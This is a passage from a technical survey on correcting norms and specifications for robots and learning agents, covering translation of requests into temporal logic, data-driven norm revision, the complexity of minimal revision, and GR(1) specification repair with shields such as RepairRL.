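The translator did worse on a request for a delivery robot. The robot was to stay still in a room for 15 minutes after 7:00, pick up food between 7:15 and 7:20, deliver it within two minutes, and stay below two metres per second. The first formula only required the robot to be still at some point in the first 15 seconds. The translator got the first requirement right by the fourth round, but then returned the same formula until the tenth round and never added the other three requirements. The restatements showed what was missing and the user kept pointing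 it out, but the translator could not use the corrections.

Both examples used a small language model with three billion parameters. Larger models did much better on the 500 requests in the main experiment, where a panel of language models stood in for the user. In a separate study, human participants wrote 40 requests and judged the restatements themselves:

| Translator | Correct at first attempt | Accepted by the panel within ten rounds | Accepted by participants within ten rounds |
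|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-0.5B | 6.8% | 7.8% | 7.5% |
| Qwen2.5-3B | 17.6% | 48.0% | 50.0% |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 45.2% | 76.0% | 62.5% |
| Qwen3.8-27B | 86.4% | 98.0% | 100.0% |
| Qwen3.8-Max | 88.6% | 99.2% | 97.5% |

The content of the objections matters. When Ye and Yin told the translator only that its formula was wrong and asked it to try again, the three-billion-parameter model got 17.5% right, compared with 44.0% when it received an explanation.

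Experts checked 634 formulas that the panel had accepted and found 629 of them correct. They did not check the formulas that the human participants accepted, so the last column of the table shows only that people were satisfied with what they read, not that the formulas were correct.

Amster, Baker and colleagues (2026) report less favourable results for restatements in *claimcheck*, which applies the same idea to program specifications and mathematical theorems. They made the test harder by rewriting many correct formulas to look different without changing their meaning. Their system classified 88% to 93% of cases correctly, depending on the formal language, averaged over faithful and faulty formulas. In Lean, a language for machine-checked mathematics, it approved about one in nine faulty statements. Showing the restating model the request lowered the score by 0.8 to 3 percentage points,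 which supports withholding it.

An inaccurate restatement can also lead a user to reject a correct formula. One request to Ye and Yin's system was to charge a battery whenever solar generation exceeds household demand. The first formula was correct, but the restatement changed "greater than" to "not equal to". The simulated user objected, the translator produced the same formula again, and this repeated for ten rounds until the system stopped without an accepted formula.

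People may be too willing to approve what they read. Siu, Leahy and Mann (2023) asked 62 people whether a robot team that followed a given STL formula would always win a game of capture the flag. With three possible answers, they were right 45% of the time, and they tended to approve formulas that allowed the team to lose. Showing the formula as English text made no significant difference. A follow-up study by Hurley, Paleja and colleagues (2024) measured 65% accuracy and found no significant benefit from more active forms of training. People may well do better with Ye and Yin's system, because comparing a sentence with one's own intention is easier than predicting everything a formula permits. But even a modest tendency to approve would reduce accuracy. When Ye and Yin made the simulated user wrongly accept 10% of the time, the share of correct results fell from 76.0% to 62.5% for the seven-billion-parameter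 model and from 99.5% to 97.4% for the strongest.

Even an accurate restatement may not remind the user of a missing exception. "The robot must never enter a ward during rest hours" exactly restates the rule the hospital robot learned, but the nurse might accept it on a quiet day without thinking of alarms. *ClarifySTL* (2026) describes a system that looks for gaps earlier by translating the same request several times, comparing the results, and asking the user about the differences. This only helps if at least one translation includes the exception, which is unlikely if the request does not mention alarms.

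An example that includes an alarm would remind the nurse far better than a sentence that doesn't mention one. *NeuroSTAR* (2026) does part of this by generating traces that one candidate translation accepts and the others reject, and using them to refine the translations. A system could show the user such traces next to the restatement, but something would still have to prompt it to include alarms in its candidate translations.

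### Mistaken labels, changed minds and second opinions

All of these methods assume that the person has one rule in mind and judges consistently by it. In Roy and Huang's program, a single mistaken label permanently eliminates the intended rule. The program cannot detect the mistake while it is narrowing down the candidates, because it only asks about traces on which two of them disagree, so at least one candidate fits whatever the user answers. It also asks so few questions that there is no repetition to expose a mistake.

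*Moral Change or Noise?* (Keswani, Cousins and colleagues, 2025) measured how steady people's moral judgments are. Over three to five sessions, 404 participants decided which of two hypothetical patients should receive a kidney, with some pairs repeated. On average, people changed their answer to the same pair 6% to 20% of the time, and more often when the choice was hard. If people mislabelled traces this often, independently each time, the chance of getting all 16 labels right would be about 37% at the 6% rate and 3% at the 20% rate. Judging a robot's visit to a ward is probably easier than allocating a kidney, but the program picks traces that two plausible rules classify differently, so its questions may be harder than average.

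A learner can cope with wrong labels by disregarding some of them, but it may then disregard real exceptions too. *Learning Linear Temporal Properties from Noisy Data* (2021) presents algorithms that look for a short formula while allowing a limited share of the examples to be misclassified. Suppose the nurse labels 100 traces, and three of them show the robot rightly entering during an alarm. A learner that tolerates 5% errors would choose the shorter rule without the exception and treat all three labels as mistakes.

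It could also be wrong to treat a changed answer as an error. Keswani and colleagues found that some participants came to rely on fewer features of the patients over time, while others seemed to vary at random. A nurse who rejects an entry on Monday and accepts the same entry on Friday may have been tired on one of those days, or may have thought it over. *Conflict-Aware Active Automata Learning* (Ferreira, Henry and colleagues, 2023) presents a framework that lets a learner recover from contradictory answers, whether they come from noise or from a change in the system under study. It was made for testing software and other systems, where a test can be repeated as often as needed. It would be simpler to show a person both answers and ask which one they stand by.

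Even when a judge is consistent, the program can misinterpret a label. When the nurse accepts the robot's entry during an alarm, they may mean that the rest rule does not apply, or that the robot broke it for a good reason. The program treats both as an exception, although the second calls for a change of priority. An agent with several norms would therefore have to ask "Did this break the rule about rest hours?" and not just "Was this all right?"

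If two people answer the questions, the result can be a rule that neither of them wants. Say one nurse would let the robot in during rest hours only for an alarm, and another only when a patient presses the call button. If the program asks the first nurse about alarms and the second about call buttons, both accept, and the robot learns both exceptions. If it swaps the questions, both refuse, and the robot learns a ban with no exceptions. The labels never contradict each other, so the program would not detect the disagreement. It would at least have to record who gave each label before it could apply a procedure for weighing stakeholders against each other, like the one in the Jiminy architecture. None of the experiments above tests this. Ye and Yin's design has a single user, and Chen and colleagues note that they could not measure disagreement with one annotator.

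Roy and Huang's program also starts from the shortest formula that fits the labels rather than from the robot's existing rule. This makes no difference if the user answers every question correctly. But if a nurse is called away after three labels, the new rule could lack parts of the old one that nobody disputed. Methods for minimal revision reduce this risk by staying close to the old rule.

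## Changing a rule as little as possible: revising traffic norms from data

A norm that people have accepted can still fail its purpose. *Reasoning about Norms Revision* (Dell'Anna, Dastani and Dalpiaz, 2018) gives the example of a ten-kilometre road with a speed limit of 15 km/h, whose designer wants no car to spend more than 35 minutes on it. At that speed the trip takes 40 minutes, so every driver who obeys the limit defeats the designer's aim. The designer could raise the limit to 20 km/h, or apply the old limit only in heavy traffic or only on the first half of the road. Each of these changes keeps most of the original norm. Cutting the fine from €10,000 to €5 would have a similar effect without changing the norm, because more drivers would exceed the limit.

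The same researchers and several colleagues later automated such revisions. Their program takes an existing norm and a set of traces labelled good or bad, and searches for a related norm that fits the labels better. An authority imposes these norms on other agents, in this case vehicles whose inner workings it doesn't know. But the method requires only a norm and labelled traces, so it could also revise a rule that a robot has learned.

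### Condition, prohibited state and deadline

Dell'Anna, Alechina and colleagues (2022), in *Data-Driven Revision of Conditional Norms in Multi-Agent Systems*, work with conditional prohibitions. Once a condition C holds, the agent must avoid a prohibited state P until a deadline D is reached. For example, in the norm "a car that enters the second kilometre of the highway must not drive faster than 70 km/h until it reaches the seventh", C is km2 ∧ car, P is sp70 (a speed above 70 km/h), and D is km7.

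A trace violates the norm if C is true at some step, P is true at the same step or a later one, and D is false at both steps and at every step between them. In LTL, the norm is G¬(C ∧ (¬D U (P ∧ ¬D))). A trace with ten violations counts the same as a trace with one.

The hospital robot's rule also fits this form, with "rest" as the condition, "enter" as the prohibited state and "day" as the deadline. "Day" is true whenever "rest" is false, but it has to be a separate proposition because the revision program can use "and" and "or" (∨) but not negation.

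A revision can weaken the norm to ban fewer traces or strengthen it to ban more. Weakening here is meant to match people's verdicts, not to make a set of rules satisfiable.

| Part | To weaken the norm | To strengthen the norm |
|---|---|---|
| Condition | Add "and …", so the norm switches on less often | Add "or …", so it switches on more often |
| Prohibited state | Add "and …", so it covers fewer states | Add "or …", so it covers more |
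| Deadline | Add "or …", so the norm ends sooner | Add "and …", so it ends later |

An alteration can mix changes from both columns.

The nurse's alarm exception can go into the deadline, though without "not" it can't go into the condition as rest ∧ ¬alarm. With the deadline day ∨ alarm, the norm is off whenever an alarm is sounding and comes back on if the alarm stops during rest hours. This norm bans exactly the same traces as G((rest ∧ ¬alarm) → ¬enter).

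### How DDNR chooses a revision

The program is called DDNR, for Data-Driven Norm Revision. It works as follows:

1. A person or another program labels each recorded trace good or bad.
2. DDNR collects the steps at which a change to the norm could make a difference. To weaken a norm, it looks at traces that violate it and collects the steps where the condition held, the steps where the prohibited state occurred, and the steps in between. To strengthen a norm, it collects steps from traces that comply.
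3. It takes propositions that are true at those steps and attaches them to the old condition, prohibited state and deadline with "and" or "or", as in the table above.
4. It combines the resulting parts into candidate norms and computes the accuracy of each one, which is the share of traces where the norm agrees with the label by banning a bad trace or allowing a good one.
5. It adopts the most accurate candidate. The old norm is also a candidate, so accuracy on the recorded traces cannot fall.

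Suppose the hospital has three labelled traces:

| Trace | Step 1 | Step 2 | Step 3 | Label | Old norm | Deadline day ∨ alarm |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | rest | rest, alarm | rest, alarm, enter | good | bans it | allows it |
| B | rest | rest | rest, enter | bad | bans it | bans it |
| C | rest | day | day, enter | good | allows it | allows it |

The old norm gets two of the three traces right. To weaken it, DDNR searches the steps between the start of rest hours and the entry, and finds the alarm at step 2 of trace A. The deadline day ∨ alarm therefore becomes a candidate, and it gets all three traces right. Some other candidates do worse than the old norm. One that bans entry only during alarms gets both A and B wrong.

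This depends on when the alarm starts in trace A. If it had started only as the robot entered, it would not have appeared at any step in between, and DDNR would never have tried it as a deadline. A more serious problem is that an obedient robot never enters during rest hours, so its own records never contain a trace like A. Someone has to supply one, either by recording what staff do during an alarm or by asking the nurse to judge an invented example.

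DDNR selects candidate revisions close to the old norm and adopts the most accurate one, even if a less accurate candidate is closer, so it doesn't minimise change. In the experiments, it used at most eight candidate values for a new speed limit, starting with those nearest the old one. If the old limit is 10 km/h and a good one would be between 30 and 40, the eight nearest values in the data might stop at 24. Dell'Anna and colleagues tried revising the same norm several times to get around this, but accuracy did not improve further.

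### The highway simulation

Dell'Anna and colleagues tested DDNR on a simulated ten-kilometre highway. In each of 100 runs, a random mix of 1,500 cars and trucks travelled the highway under a randomly chosen speed norm. Three quarters of the vehicles always obeyed the norm, and the rest drove as fast as they could. Each vehicle's trace had one step per kilometre, which recorded its type, top speed and shortest distance from the vehicle ahead.

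A program labelled a trip good if the vehicle's CO2 emissions stayed below 100 grams per second and the trip took less than 450 seconds, which requires an average speed above 80 km/h. DDNR received the labels but not these criteria, and its norms could not refer to emissions.

| Permitted revision | Mean accuracy with DDNR's choice | Mean accuracy with a random candidate |
|---|---|---|
| None (original norms) | 54% | – |
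| Weakening | 56% | 52% |
| Strengthening | 75% | 51% |
| Alteration | 78% | 51% |

The random candidates did no better than the original norms, so the improvement comes from choosing by accuracy. Weakening helped little because most of the original norms were already too weak. On average, 44% of all trips were bad trips that the norm allowed. Alteration reduced this to 18%, and the share of good trips that the norm banned stayed below 5%.

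When Dell'Anna and colleagues revised the norms using three quarters of the trips from each run, accuracy on the remaining quarter was also 78%. On trips from a simulation with no norm in force, accuracy was only 59%, compared with 50% for the original norms. The second test is probably the better guide, because drivers change their behaviour when a norm changes. Neither test put a revised norm into force, so the results do not show whether one would reduce emissions or travel times.

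DDNR can even revise a norm in the wrong direction. Dell'Anna and colleagues describe a speed limit so low that it causes a traffic jam. Every vehicle obeys the limit and every trip is bad, so DDNR can only improve its accuracy by making the norm stricter, so that it bans more trips. The right remedy may be to raise the limit. DDNR treats each label as a judgement of the driver's behaviour, so if a driver marks a trip as bad because the limit was too low, DDNR could lower it further.

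In a further experiment, each run had a speed norm and a distance norm, such as one that forbids cars to come within ten metres of the vehicle ahead between the second and seventh kilometres. DDNR either chose the best revision of each norm separately or looked for the best pair. These are the average numbers of trips out of 1,500:

| Norms | Good trips that break at least one norm | Bad trips that break neither |
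|---|---|---|
| Original | 43 | 688 |
| Revised separately | 92 | 207 |
| Revised together | 38 | 355 |

Revising the two norms separately caught more bad trips, but it also more than doubled the number of good trips that broke a norm. Each norm misclassifies some trips that the other doesn't, and a vehicle has to satisfy both. So a person who corrects one norm should see how the corrected norm works with the others. The experiment treats the two norms as equally important, so it doesn't test priorities between them.

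### Why the smallest sufficient change is hard to find

In *The Complexity of Data-Driven Norm Synthesis and Revision*, Dell'Anna, Alechina and colleagues (2021) study truly minimal revision, which they consider useful when people already accept the existing norm. They ask whether some norm agrees with every label and differs from the old norm by no more than a given amount. The difference could be measured, for example, by counting the alternatives added to or removed from the "or" lists in the three parts.

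They prove that this problem is NP-complete. A computer can check a proposed answer quickly, but a method that always found an answer quickly could also be used to quickly solve a large family of other problems that have no known fast method.

The proof first considers the problem of finding any norm that fits the labels, without requiring it to be close to an old one. It shows that this is at least as hard as a standard puzzle called 3SAT. The puzzle gives a list of clauses, such as "x is true, or y is true, or z is false", and asks for truth values that satisfy all of them. Dell'Anna and colleagues translate the puzzle into labelled traces:

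- The trace (s, t) is bad, while s alone and t alone are good. This forces s to be a condition state and t to be a prohibited state. A trace that goes from s to t can then be good only if a deadline state comes between them.
- Each variable has two states, one for "true" and one for "false". The good trace (s, x-false, x-true, t) means that at least one of x's two states must be a deadline. The bad trace (s, x-false, t, s, x-true, t) means that they can't both be. Choosing the deadlines therefore amounts to choosing a truth value for every variable.
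- Each clause becomes a good trace. The clause above becomes (s, x-true, y-true, z-false, t), which needs a deadline among its three middle states. This is the same as requiring at least one part of the clause to be true.

A few more good traces prevent the variables' states from being used as conditions or prohibited states. A norm that fits all the labels then exists if and only if the puzzle has a solution.

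Minimal revision is at least as hard as finding any norm that fits the data. With a finite vocabulary, there is a largest possible difference between two norms. If the permitted change is that large, every norm is close enough to the original, and the two problems are the same.

The result concerns the worst case, and small problems can still be easy. Three propositions allow eight states, and so 256 different formulas for each part of the norm and about 17 million norms, which a computer can check one by one. A fourth proposition raises the number of norms to about 280 trillion. The highway has more than a hundred propositions, so DDNR can only search for a good revision instead of the best one.

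### An objection that no conditional norm can express

Sometimes no norm of this form fits the labels. Dell'Anna and colleagues give an example with one good trace, (s1, s2, s3), and one bad trace, (s1, s1, s2, s3). The bad trace differs only in staying in s1 for one more step.

If a prohibition bans the bad trace, that trace contains a condition state that is either prohibited itself or followed by a prohibited state with no deadline in between. Removing the repeated s1 doesn't change this, so the prohibition also bans the good trace. According to Dell'Anna and colleagues, conditional obligations and sets of several norms can't separate the two traces either.

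If s1 means that the robot is waiting at a patient's bedside, a nurse might reasonably accept a wait of one step but not two. No conditional norm can express this distinction, so DDNR would return a norm that gets one of the two labels wrong. The nurse could not tell whether the error arose because the norm language is too limited, the search missed a better norm, or other labels outweighed the nurse's.

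LTL can express the objection as G¬(wait ∧ X wait), but the formula for a conditional prohibition contains no X, and a formula without X cannot distinguish a state that lasts one step from the same state lasting two. A designer could allow X in norms or add a proposition for "has already waited one step", but the nurse cannot do either by labelling traces. The program should therefore at least warn the nurse when no norm fits. Checking whether any norm fits is NP-complete, so the warning may only be practical for small vocabularies.

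### Whether people prefer minimal changes

The idea of changing as little as possible has a long history in belief revision theory, which studies how an agent should change its beliefs when new information contradicts them. In an example from *From Doyle to AGM* (Almeida and Casals, 2026), someone believes that John was born in Portugal, that Pedro was born in Massaguassú, and that the two are compatriots, then learns that Massaguassú is in Brazil. They have to give up at least one of the old beliefs, but logic does not determine which. The dominant theory, called AGM after its three founders' initials, uses a ranking of beliefs to decide, but Almeida and Casals note that it offers little guidance on where to get the ranking. For conflicting norms, *Reasoning and Planning with Dynamically Changing Norms* (2026) uses the order in which the agent acquired them and whether one norm covers all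 the cases of another.

Minimal change can also prevent an agent from learning. *Who is Afraid of Minimal Revision?* (Baccini, Christoff and colleagues, 2025) discusses a method that responds to each observation by moving the most plausible possibility that fits it to the top of the ranking and leaving the rest in order. The paper's example of how this fails can be adapted to the hospital. Suppose the robot thinks that the ban is lifted only by alarms, only by call buttons, or by both, and considers "both" the least likely. When the nurse approves an entry for an alarm, the robot adopts "only alarms". An approval for a call button then switches it to "only call buttons", and the next alarm switches it back, so it never arrives at "both". Starting with "both" at the top would not help, because approvals alone could then never lead the robot to "only alarms".

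Letting the nurse also reject entries solves this problem. Baccini and colleagues prove that minimal revision can learn from positive and negative data if there are finitely many possibilities and the initial ranking is suitable. However, some of their results do not hold when observations may be wrong, as people's labels sometimes are.

In *How Do People Revise Inconsistent Beliefs?*, Vasileiou, Rago and colleagues (2025) examined whether people themselves revise minimally, using three online studies with nine everyday scenarios each. In one scenario, participants read that people with a fever have a high temperature and that Maria had a fever, but that she did not have a high temperature.

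| Study | Participants | Task | Non-minimal revisions |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 62 | Explain the contradiction | 83.4% |
| 2 | 60 | Read an explanation, then say which statements to keep, discard or alter | 85.5% |
| 3 | 60 | The same, with each general rule split into specific cases | 67.2% |

The percentages exclude the 11% to 13% of responses that the researchers could not classify.

The first two figures are less striking than they look. Vasileiou and colleagues counted a revision as non-minimal if it changed a general rule, for instance by suggesting that Maria had taken medicine to lower her temperature. They counted it as minimal if it only changed a fact, such as whether Maria had a fever. They reason that a rule contains more information than a fact, but they acknowledge that the classical notion of minimality would allow either change. In the second study, participants heard that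 the explanations came from a trustworthy source, and the explanations were exceptions to the rules, so most people altered the rules. The nurse's alarm exception is one of the smallest useful edits available for a norm. The two studies are therefore stronger evidence for letting people add exceptions than against minimal revision.

The third study is stronger evidence because it counted the changes participants made. One change was enough to remove the contradiction in the two simpler types of scenario, but participants averaged 2.14 changes in the simplest type and 2.87 in the next. In the most complex type, at most two changes were necessary, and participants made 3.81 on average.

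Even so, some of the extra changes follow from the explanation. One scenario had separate statements about whether orange juice and cola give energy to Tom and to Sarah. Participants learned that orange juice had not given Tom energy, and that a metabolic disorder can have this effect. Anyone who concludes that Tom has such a disorder should doubt the statement about Tom and cola too. That revises two statements, but an agent that stored one general rule about sugary drinks would need only one exception. How large a revision looks depends partly on how the agent stores its rules.

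None of the scenarios involved norms, which should not be revised in quite the same way as beliefs. Maria's normal temperature is evidence against the rule about fevers. When a robot enters a ward during rest hours, it breaks the rest norm, but this is evidence against the norm only if someone judges that the entry was right. Other people may also rely on a norm, as patients do when they expect to sleep undisturbed, which is a reason to change it more cautiously than a private belief.

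The preference for explanations may carry over better than the preference for large changes. Suppose the nurse says the robot should enter during an alarm because someone may be in danger. The same reason applies to a patient who has fallen out of bed without setting off an alarm. A minimal revision would leave the robot in the corridor. A revision based on the reason would send it in, but would also permit entries the nurse has never considered. The robot should therefore describe some of those cases and ask before adopting the wider exception.

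## Repairing a specification from the ways it can fail

In the methods so far, a correction starts when a person objects to a rule or judges some behaviour. A program can also detect some faults in a set of norms on its own, before the robot acts. Suppose the hospital robot has the rest rule, G(rest → ¬enter), and the duty to answer alarms, G(alarm → F enter). If an alarm sounds and rest hours never end, the robot has to break one of the two.

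A program can find such cases and derive repairs from them. Two systems do this in much the same way, but in one the robot asks its user to approve each repair, while in the other the program makes the repair without asking.

### A game against the environment

To find these cases, a program treats the specification as a game. The environment controls some propositions, such as rest and alarm, and the robot controls others, such as enter. At every step the environment sets its propositions, then the robot sees them and sets its own. The robot wins if the resulting infinite trace satisfies the specification.

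A specification is realizable if the robot has a strategy that satisfies it whatever the environment does. Computing such a strategy is called synthesis. Otherwise, the environment has a counter-strategy, a plan that makes the robot fail however it responds. The two hospital rules are satisfiable, because the robot can obey both on any trace without an alarm. But they are not realizable, because the robot doesn't control the alarm or the length of rest hours.

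For LTL as a whole, synthesis can take time that grows doubly exponentially with the length of the formula. Researchers therefore often use a fragment called generalized reactivity of rank 1, or GR(1), where the time is polynomial in the size of the game. A GR(1) specification has the form "assumptions → guarantees". Each side can contain three kinds of formula:

| Kind | Form | Example |
|---|---|---|
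| Starting condition | No temporal operator | ¬enter: the robot starts outside the ward |
| Step rule | G over the present and next step | G(rest → ¬enter) |
| Recurring goal | GF | GF ¬rest: rest hours keep coming to an end |

GF p means that p is true infinitely often. The duty to answer alarms, which the Tufts planner could not use, can be written in this form by adding one proposition that becomes true when an alarm sounds and false when the robot enters. The recurring goal is for this proposition to be false.

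*Learning to adapt GR(1) specifications through degradation* (Georgescu, Alrajeh and Uchitel, 2026) uses a stricter definition than a plain "if … then", which would let the robot break a rule now and be excused if the environment broke an assumption later. The robot must keep its step rules for as long as the environment has kept its own. Once the environment breaks one, the robot has no further obligations under the specification.

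### From a counter-strategy to a missing assumption

The environment's counter-strategy in the hospital is to sound an alarm and make rest hours last forever. *Counter-Strategy Guided Refinement of GR(1) Temporal Logic Specifications* (Alur, Moarref and Topcu, 2013) shows how a program can derive a repair from a counter-strategy. The program looks for a formula that is true in every run of the counter-strategy and adds its negation as an assumption. Here every run satisfies FG rest, "from some point on, it is always rest hours", so the program adds GF ¬rest. This assumption rules out the counter-strategy, and the robot can now win by waiting until rest hours end and then going in.

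One round of repair may not be enough. In an example from Alur and colleagues, a system has to issue valid grants again and again, but no grant is valid while a "clear" signal is on. The environment wins by keeping both the request and clear signals on. The program first tries the assumption that requests stop from time to time. The environment then wins by varying the requests and leaving the clear signal on, so the program derives further assumptions from this new counter-strategy.

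Two of the three repairs Alur and colleagues list imply that the clear signal never comes on. They point out that this makes the specification realizable but may not be what the designer intended. Their program lets the user choose among the candidate repairs, or it can search through them automatically.

The hospital has the same problem. Every run of the counter-strategy includes an alarm, so "no alarm ever sounds" is another candidate that would make the specification realizable. GF ¬rest is true, but it isn't much better, because a robot that relies on it can respond to an alarm at two o'clock by entering at three, when rest hours end, and still obey both norms. The nurse's alarm exception resolves the same conflict by changing a guarantee, and it lets the robot enter at once. So a repair that leaves every norm intact can be worse than one that weakens a norm.

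### A robot that asks about its assumptions

Boteanu, Arkin and colleagues (2017), in *Robot-Initiated Specification Repair through Grounded Language Interaction*, put the candidate assumptions to the user as questions. Their robot, a Baxter, picks up coloured cubes on a table and puts them in bins or stacks them. The dialogue works as follows:

1. The user gives an instruction in English. A trained language model translates it into an LTL specification, and the system attempts synthesis.
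2. If the specification is unrealizable, the system adds what the robot currently perceives, such as a blue cube on the table and an open bin, and tries again.
3. If that fails, the system computes a counter-strategy and derives candidate assumptions from it, using a simplified version of the method by Alur and colleagues. Each candidate says that some combination of sensor readings will occur infinitely often.
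4. The robot turns a candidate into a yes-or-no question.
5. If the user says yes, the system adds the assumption and attempts synthesis again. It repeats steps 3 to 5 until synthesis succeeds or the user has rejected every question.

For example, the robot can only pick up a blue cube it sees, so the environment can win by keeping the cube out of sight. The robot asks, "Will the blue block remain within reach?" If it needs a red cube with another cube on top, it also asks the user, "will you remove the block on top of red cube?"

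That last question is really a request. The user is part of the environment in the game, so a promise by the user has the same form as a fact about the table. A user who says yes has agreed to do something, perhaps without realizing that the robot's plan depends on it.

The wording is also stronger than the formula, because "remain within reach" suggests that the blue cube never leaves, while the formula requires only that the robot see it again and again. Someone who means to borrow the cube for a minute might say no, and the robot would then lack a true assumption. A mistaken yes is hard to detect, because no finite recording can refute a recurring goal, just as none can refute the duty to answer alarms.

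The user can't change a guarantee in this dialogue. But each time the user accepts an assumption, the robot is obliged to do less, because its guarantees then depend on that assumption too. The method can also add unnecessary assumptions. *Minimal Assumptions Refinement for GR(1) Specifications* notes that this kind of search adds assumptions one after another without going back to check whether a smaller set would be enough.

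 In a dialogue, the weakness that this 2019 paper describes would mean asking people for promises that the robot could do without.

A truthful answer can also lead to a bad result. If the hospital robot asked, "Will rest hours end?", the nurse would say yes, and the robot would be free to answer alarms an hour late. The question doesn't mention alarms, so the nurse has no reason to object. To judge the repair, the nurse would need to hear how the robot plans to use the assumption.

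The evaluation doesn't test any of this. Boteanu and colleagues showed online workers videos of a simulated robot sorting or stacking cubes and asked them to type instructions that would produce the same behaviour. The researchers selected 60 of these instructions, 39 for sorting and 21 for stacking, and annotated them with the correct meaning. They then measured how many complete annotations the language model could reproduce:

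| Training | Sorting | Stacking | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| One model for both tasks | 25 of 39 | 17 of 21 | 42 of 60 |
| A separate model for each task | 28 of 39 | 19 of 21 | 47 of 60 |

The researchers tested the model on the same instructions they had trained it on, so these figures probably overstate how well it would perform on new ones. When the model misinterprets an instruction, the questions that follow are about the wrong task. They also ran the dialogue on the physical robot, but report no data on whether people understood the questions, answered them correctly, or got the behaviour they wanted.

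### RepairRL: repair without asking

*Adaptive GR(1)-Specification Repair for Liveness-Preserving Shielding in Reinforcement Learning* (Georgescu, Goodall and colleagues, first posted November 2025) presents RepairRL, a system that supervises a reinforcement learning agent. Such an agent is a program that learns by trial and error which actions bring the most reward. A safety filter called a shield checks each action the agent proposes and substitutes another if the action would break a rule or lead to a state from which the environment could force a failure.

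The system computes the shield from a GR(1) specification, so the shield is only reliable while the assumptions hold. When a monitor detects that the environment has broken one, RepairRL pauses the agent and does the following:

1. It weakens the assumptions until they allow what has just happened.
2. It checks whether the original guarantees are still realizable. If they are, it builds a new shield and the agent continues.
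3. If they are not, it computes counter-strategies and uses them to weaken the guarantees until the specification is realizable.
4. It builds a shield from the result, and the agent continues.

The repair procedure builds on *Adapting specifications for reactive controllers* (Buckworth, Alrajeh and colleagues, 2023). No person takes part in any of the steps.

The two systems change the assumptions in opposite directions. Boteanu's robot has too few assumptions and adds some, which makes its specification easier to satisfy. RepairRL weakens an assumption that turned out to be false, so the guarantees must hold in more situations than before, which may be impossible.

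The mine pump, a standard test problem, shows how. A controller has to pump water out of a mine without igniting methane:

| Formula | Meaning |
|---|---|
| Guarantee 1: G(highwater → X pump) | After high water, the pump is on at the next step |
| Guarantee 2: G(methane → X ¬pump) | After methane, the pump is off at the next step |
| Assumption 1: G((Y pump ∧ pump) → X ¬highwater) | Two steps of pumping bring the water down (Y means "at the previous step") |
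| Assumption 2: G(¬highwater ∨ ¬methane) | High water and methane never occur together |

Suppose that high water and methane do occur together at step 5. At step 6, the first guarantee requires the pump to be on and the second requires it to be off. RepairRL removes the second assumption, since it is false. The specification is now unrealizable, because the environment can win by producing high water and methane at once. One of the guarantees has to give way, and there are two obvious ways to do it:

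- G((highwater ∧ ¬methane) → X pump) leaves the pump off when both occur, so the mine may flood.
- G((methane ∧ ¬highwater) → X ¬pump) allows pumping when both occur, so the mine may explode.

Each repair adds one exception to one rule, so preferring the smaller change is no help in choosing between them. Georgescu and colleagues choose the first because they assume that running the pump when methane is present is highly dangerous. Hardly anyone would disagree, but none of the formulas represents danger. The new exception in effect ranks the methane rule above the water rule, although the original specification contains no ranking.

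Georgescu, Alrajeh and Uchitel, three of the same researchers, later used this example to argue that logic alone isn't enough to make such a choice. They conclude that when two repairs give up different guarantees and neither repaired specification is logically stronger than the other, the program should keep both for a "domain-aware stakeholder" to consider.

### What the experiments measured

Georgescu and colleagues trained agents in a simulated mine where high water and methane never coincided, then tested them in one where they could. Rewards are negative because they consist of costs, so a number closer to zero is better:

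| Controller | Mean reward in the test | Success in the test |
|---|---|---|
| Fixed controller, original specification | −821 | 0% |
| Fixed controller, repaired specification | −1,018 | 100% |
| Learning agent, no shield | −672 | 0% |
| Learning agent, original shield | −747 | 0% |
| Learning agent, RepairRL | −765 | 100% |

RepairRL earned a much higher reward than the other controller that succeeded, and nearly as much as the agent whose shield stayed the same. That shield allowed any action whenever the two guarantees conflicted. In the test, the agent with the unchanged shield followed the pumping rule in every run and the methane rule in none, because the reward included a penalty for high water but none for pumping in methane. A conflict left unrepaired can therefore be settled by the reward before people decide how to resolve it, as it was here, at the risk of an explosion.

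Success in the table means satisfying the repaired guarantees. This is a reasonable measure, because no controller can satisfy the original ones when high water and methane coincide. But a program that weakened the methane rule instead could also have scored 100% against its own repaired guarantees. The score shows that the shield enforces the repaired rules, but not whether the program weakened the right one.

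The second experiment used the Atari game *Seaquest*, in which a submarine rescues divers and must surface for oxygen. The specification includes a guarantee never to run out of oxygen and recurring goals to rescue divers at four depths. It also includes the assumption that oxygen falls by one unit per step under water. In the test, oxygen began falling by two units per step once it had dropped to 48 out of 64.

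RepairRL removed the broken assumption, found the specification unrealizable, and removed the rescue goals for the two greatest depths. If the faster rate lasts for a whole dive, the arithmetic supports removing those goals, because a full tank lasts 32 steps and the round trip takes 34 steps to the second-deepest divers and 46 to the deepest.

| Agent in the test | Mean score | Never ran out of oxygen |
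|---|---|---|
| Original shield | 0 | 0% |
| RepairRL | 58.8 | 100% |
| Shield repaired in advance | 75.6 | 100% |
| Two methods that learn from safety penalties | 20.0 and 22.5 | 100% |

Success here covers only the oxygen guarantee, so an agent that rescued no divers could still have scored 100%. Georgescu and colleagues left the rescue goals out of the measure because a shield can keep a rescue possible but can't make the agent carry it out.

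They describe the repair as weakening the affected goals, but the program's record lists both as removed. The submarine then no longer has to rescue the deeper divers, even on a later dive when its oxygen falls at the normal rate. A narrower repair might have been GF(rescue ∨ fast), which excuses the submarine from a rescue goal only if the faster rate keeps occurring.

### What the soundness theorem promises

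Georgescu and colleagues prove that if the original specification was realizable and the environment has broken an assumption, their repair has four properties:

1. The new assumptions allow the behaviour that broke the old ones.
2. The new specification is realizable.
3. Every trace that satisfied the old assumptions satisfies the new ones.
4. Every trace that satisfied the old guarantees satisfies the new ones.

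This result is useful for an agent that has to keep operating, because it means a correct shield exists after the repair. But it doesn't limit how much the repair gives up. For example, a specification that replaces every assumption and guarantee with "true" has all four properties but requires nothing of the agent. Georgescu and colleagues say the search reaches such empty guarantees only if every less drastic repair fails.

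Earlier searches of this kind have removed more from specifications than necessary. Georgescu, Alrajeh and Uchitel describe a controller on a computer chip, called an arbiter, that grants two devices access to a shared connection. The specification assumed that the arbiter was always active and guaranteed that it would grant no access while inactive. After the arbiter became inactive once, the method by Buckworth and colleagues dropped both the assumption and the guarantee. Weakening the assumption to "the arbiter is active infinitely often" would have preserved all four guarantees, but their search didn't include such assumptions. The newer method includes them, and in five case studies it found repairs that kept every original guarantee.

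The fourth property also means that a repair can only weaken the guarantees. If the mine's ventilation improves or the submarine's oxygen supply returns to normal, the procedure does not restore what an earlier repair removed. Over a long deployment, a series of individually justified repairs could leave the agent with very few obligations.

### Widening a time limit

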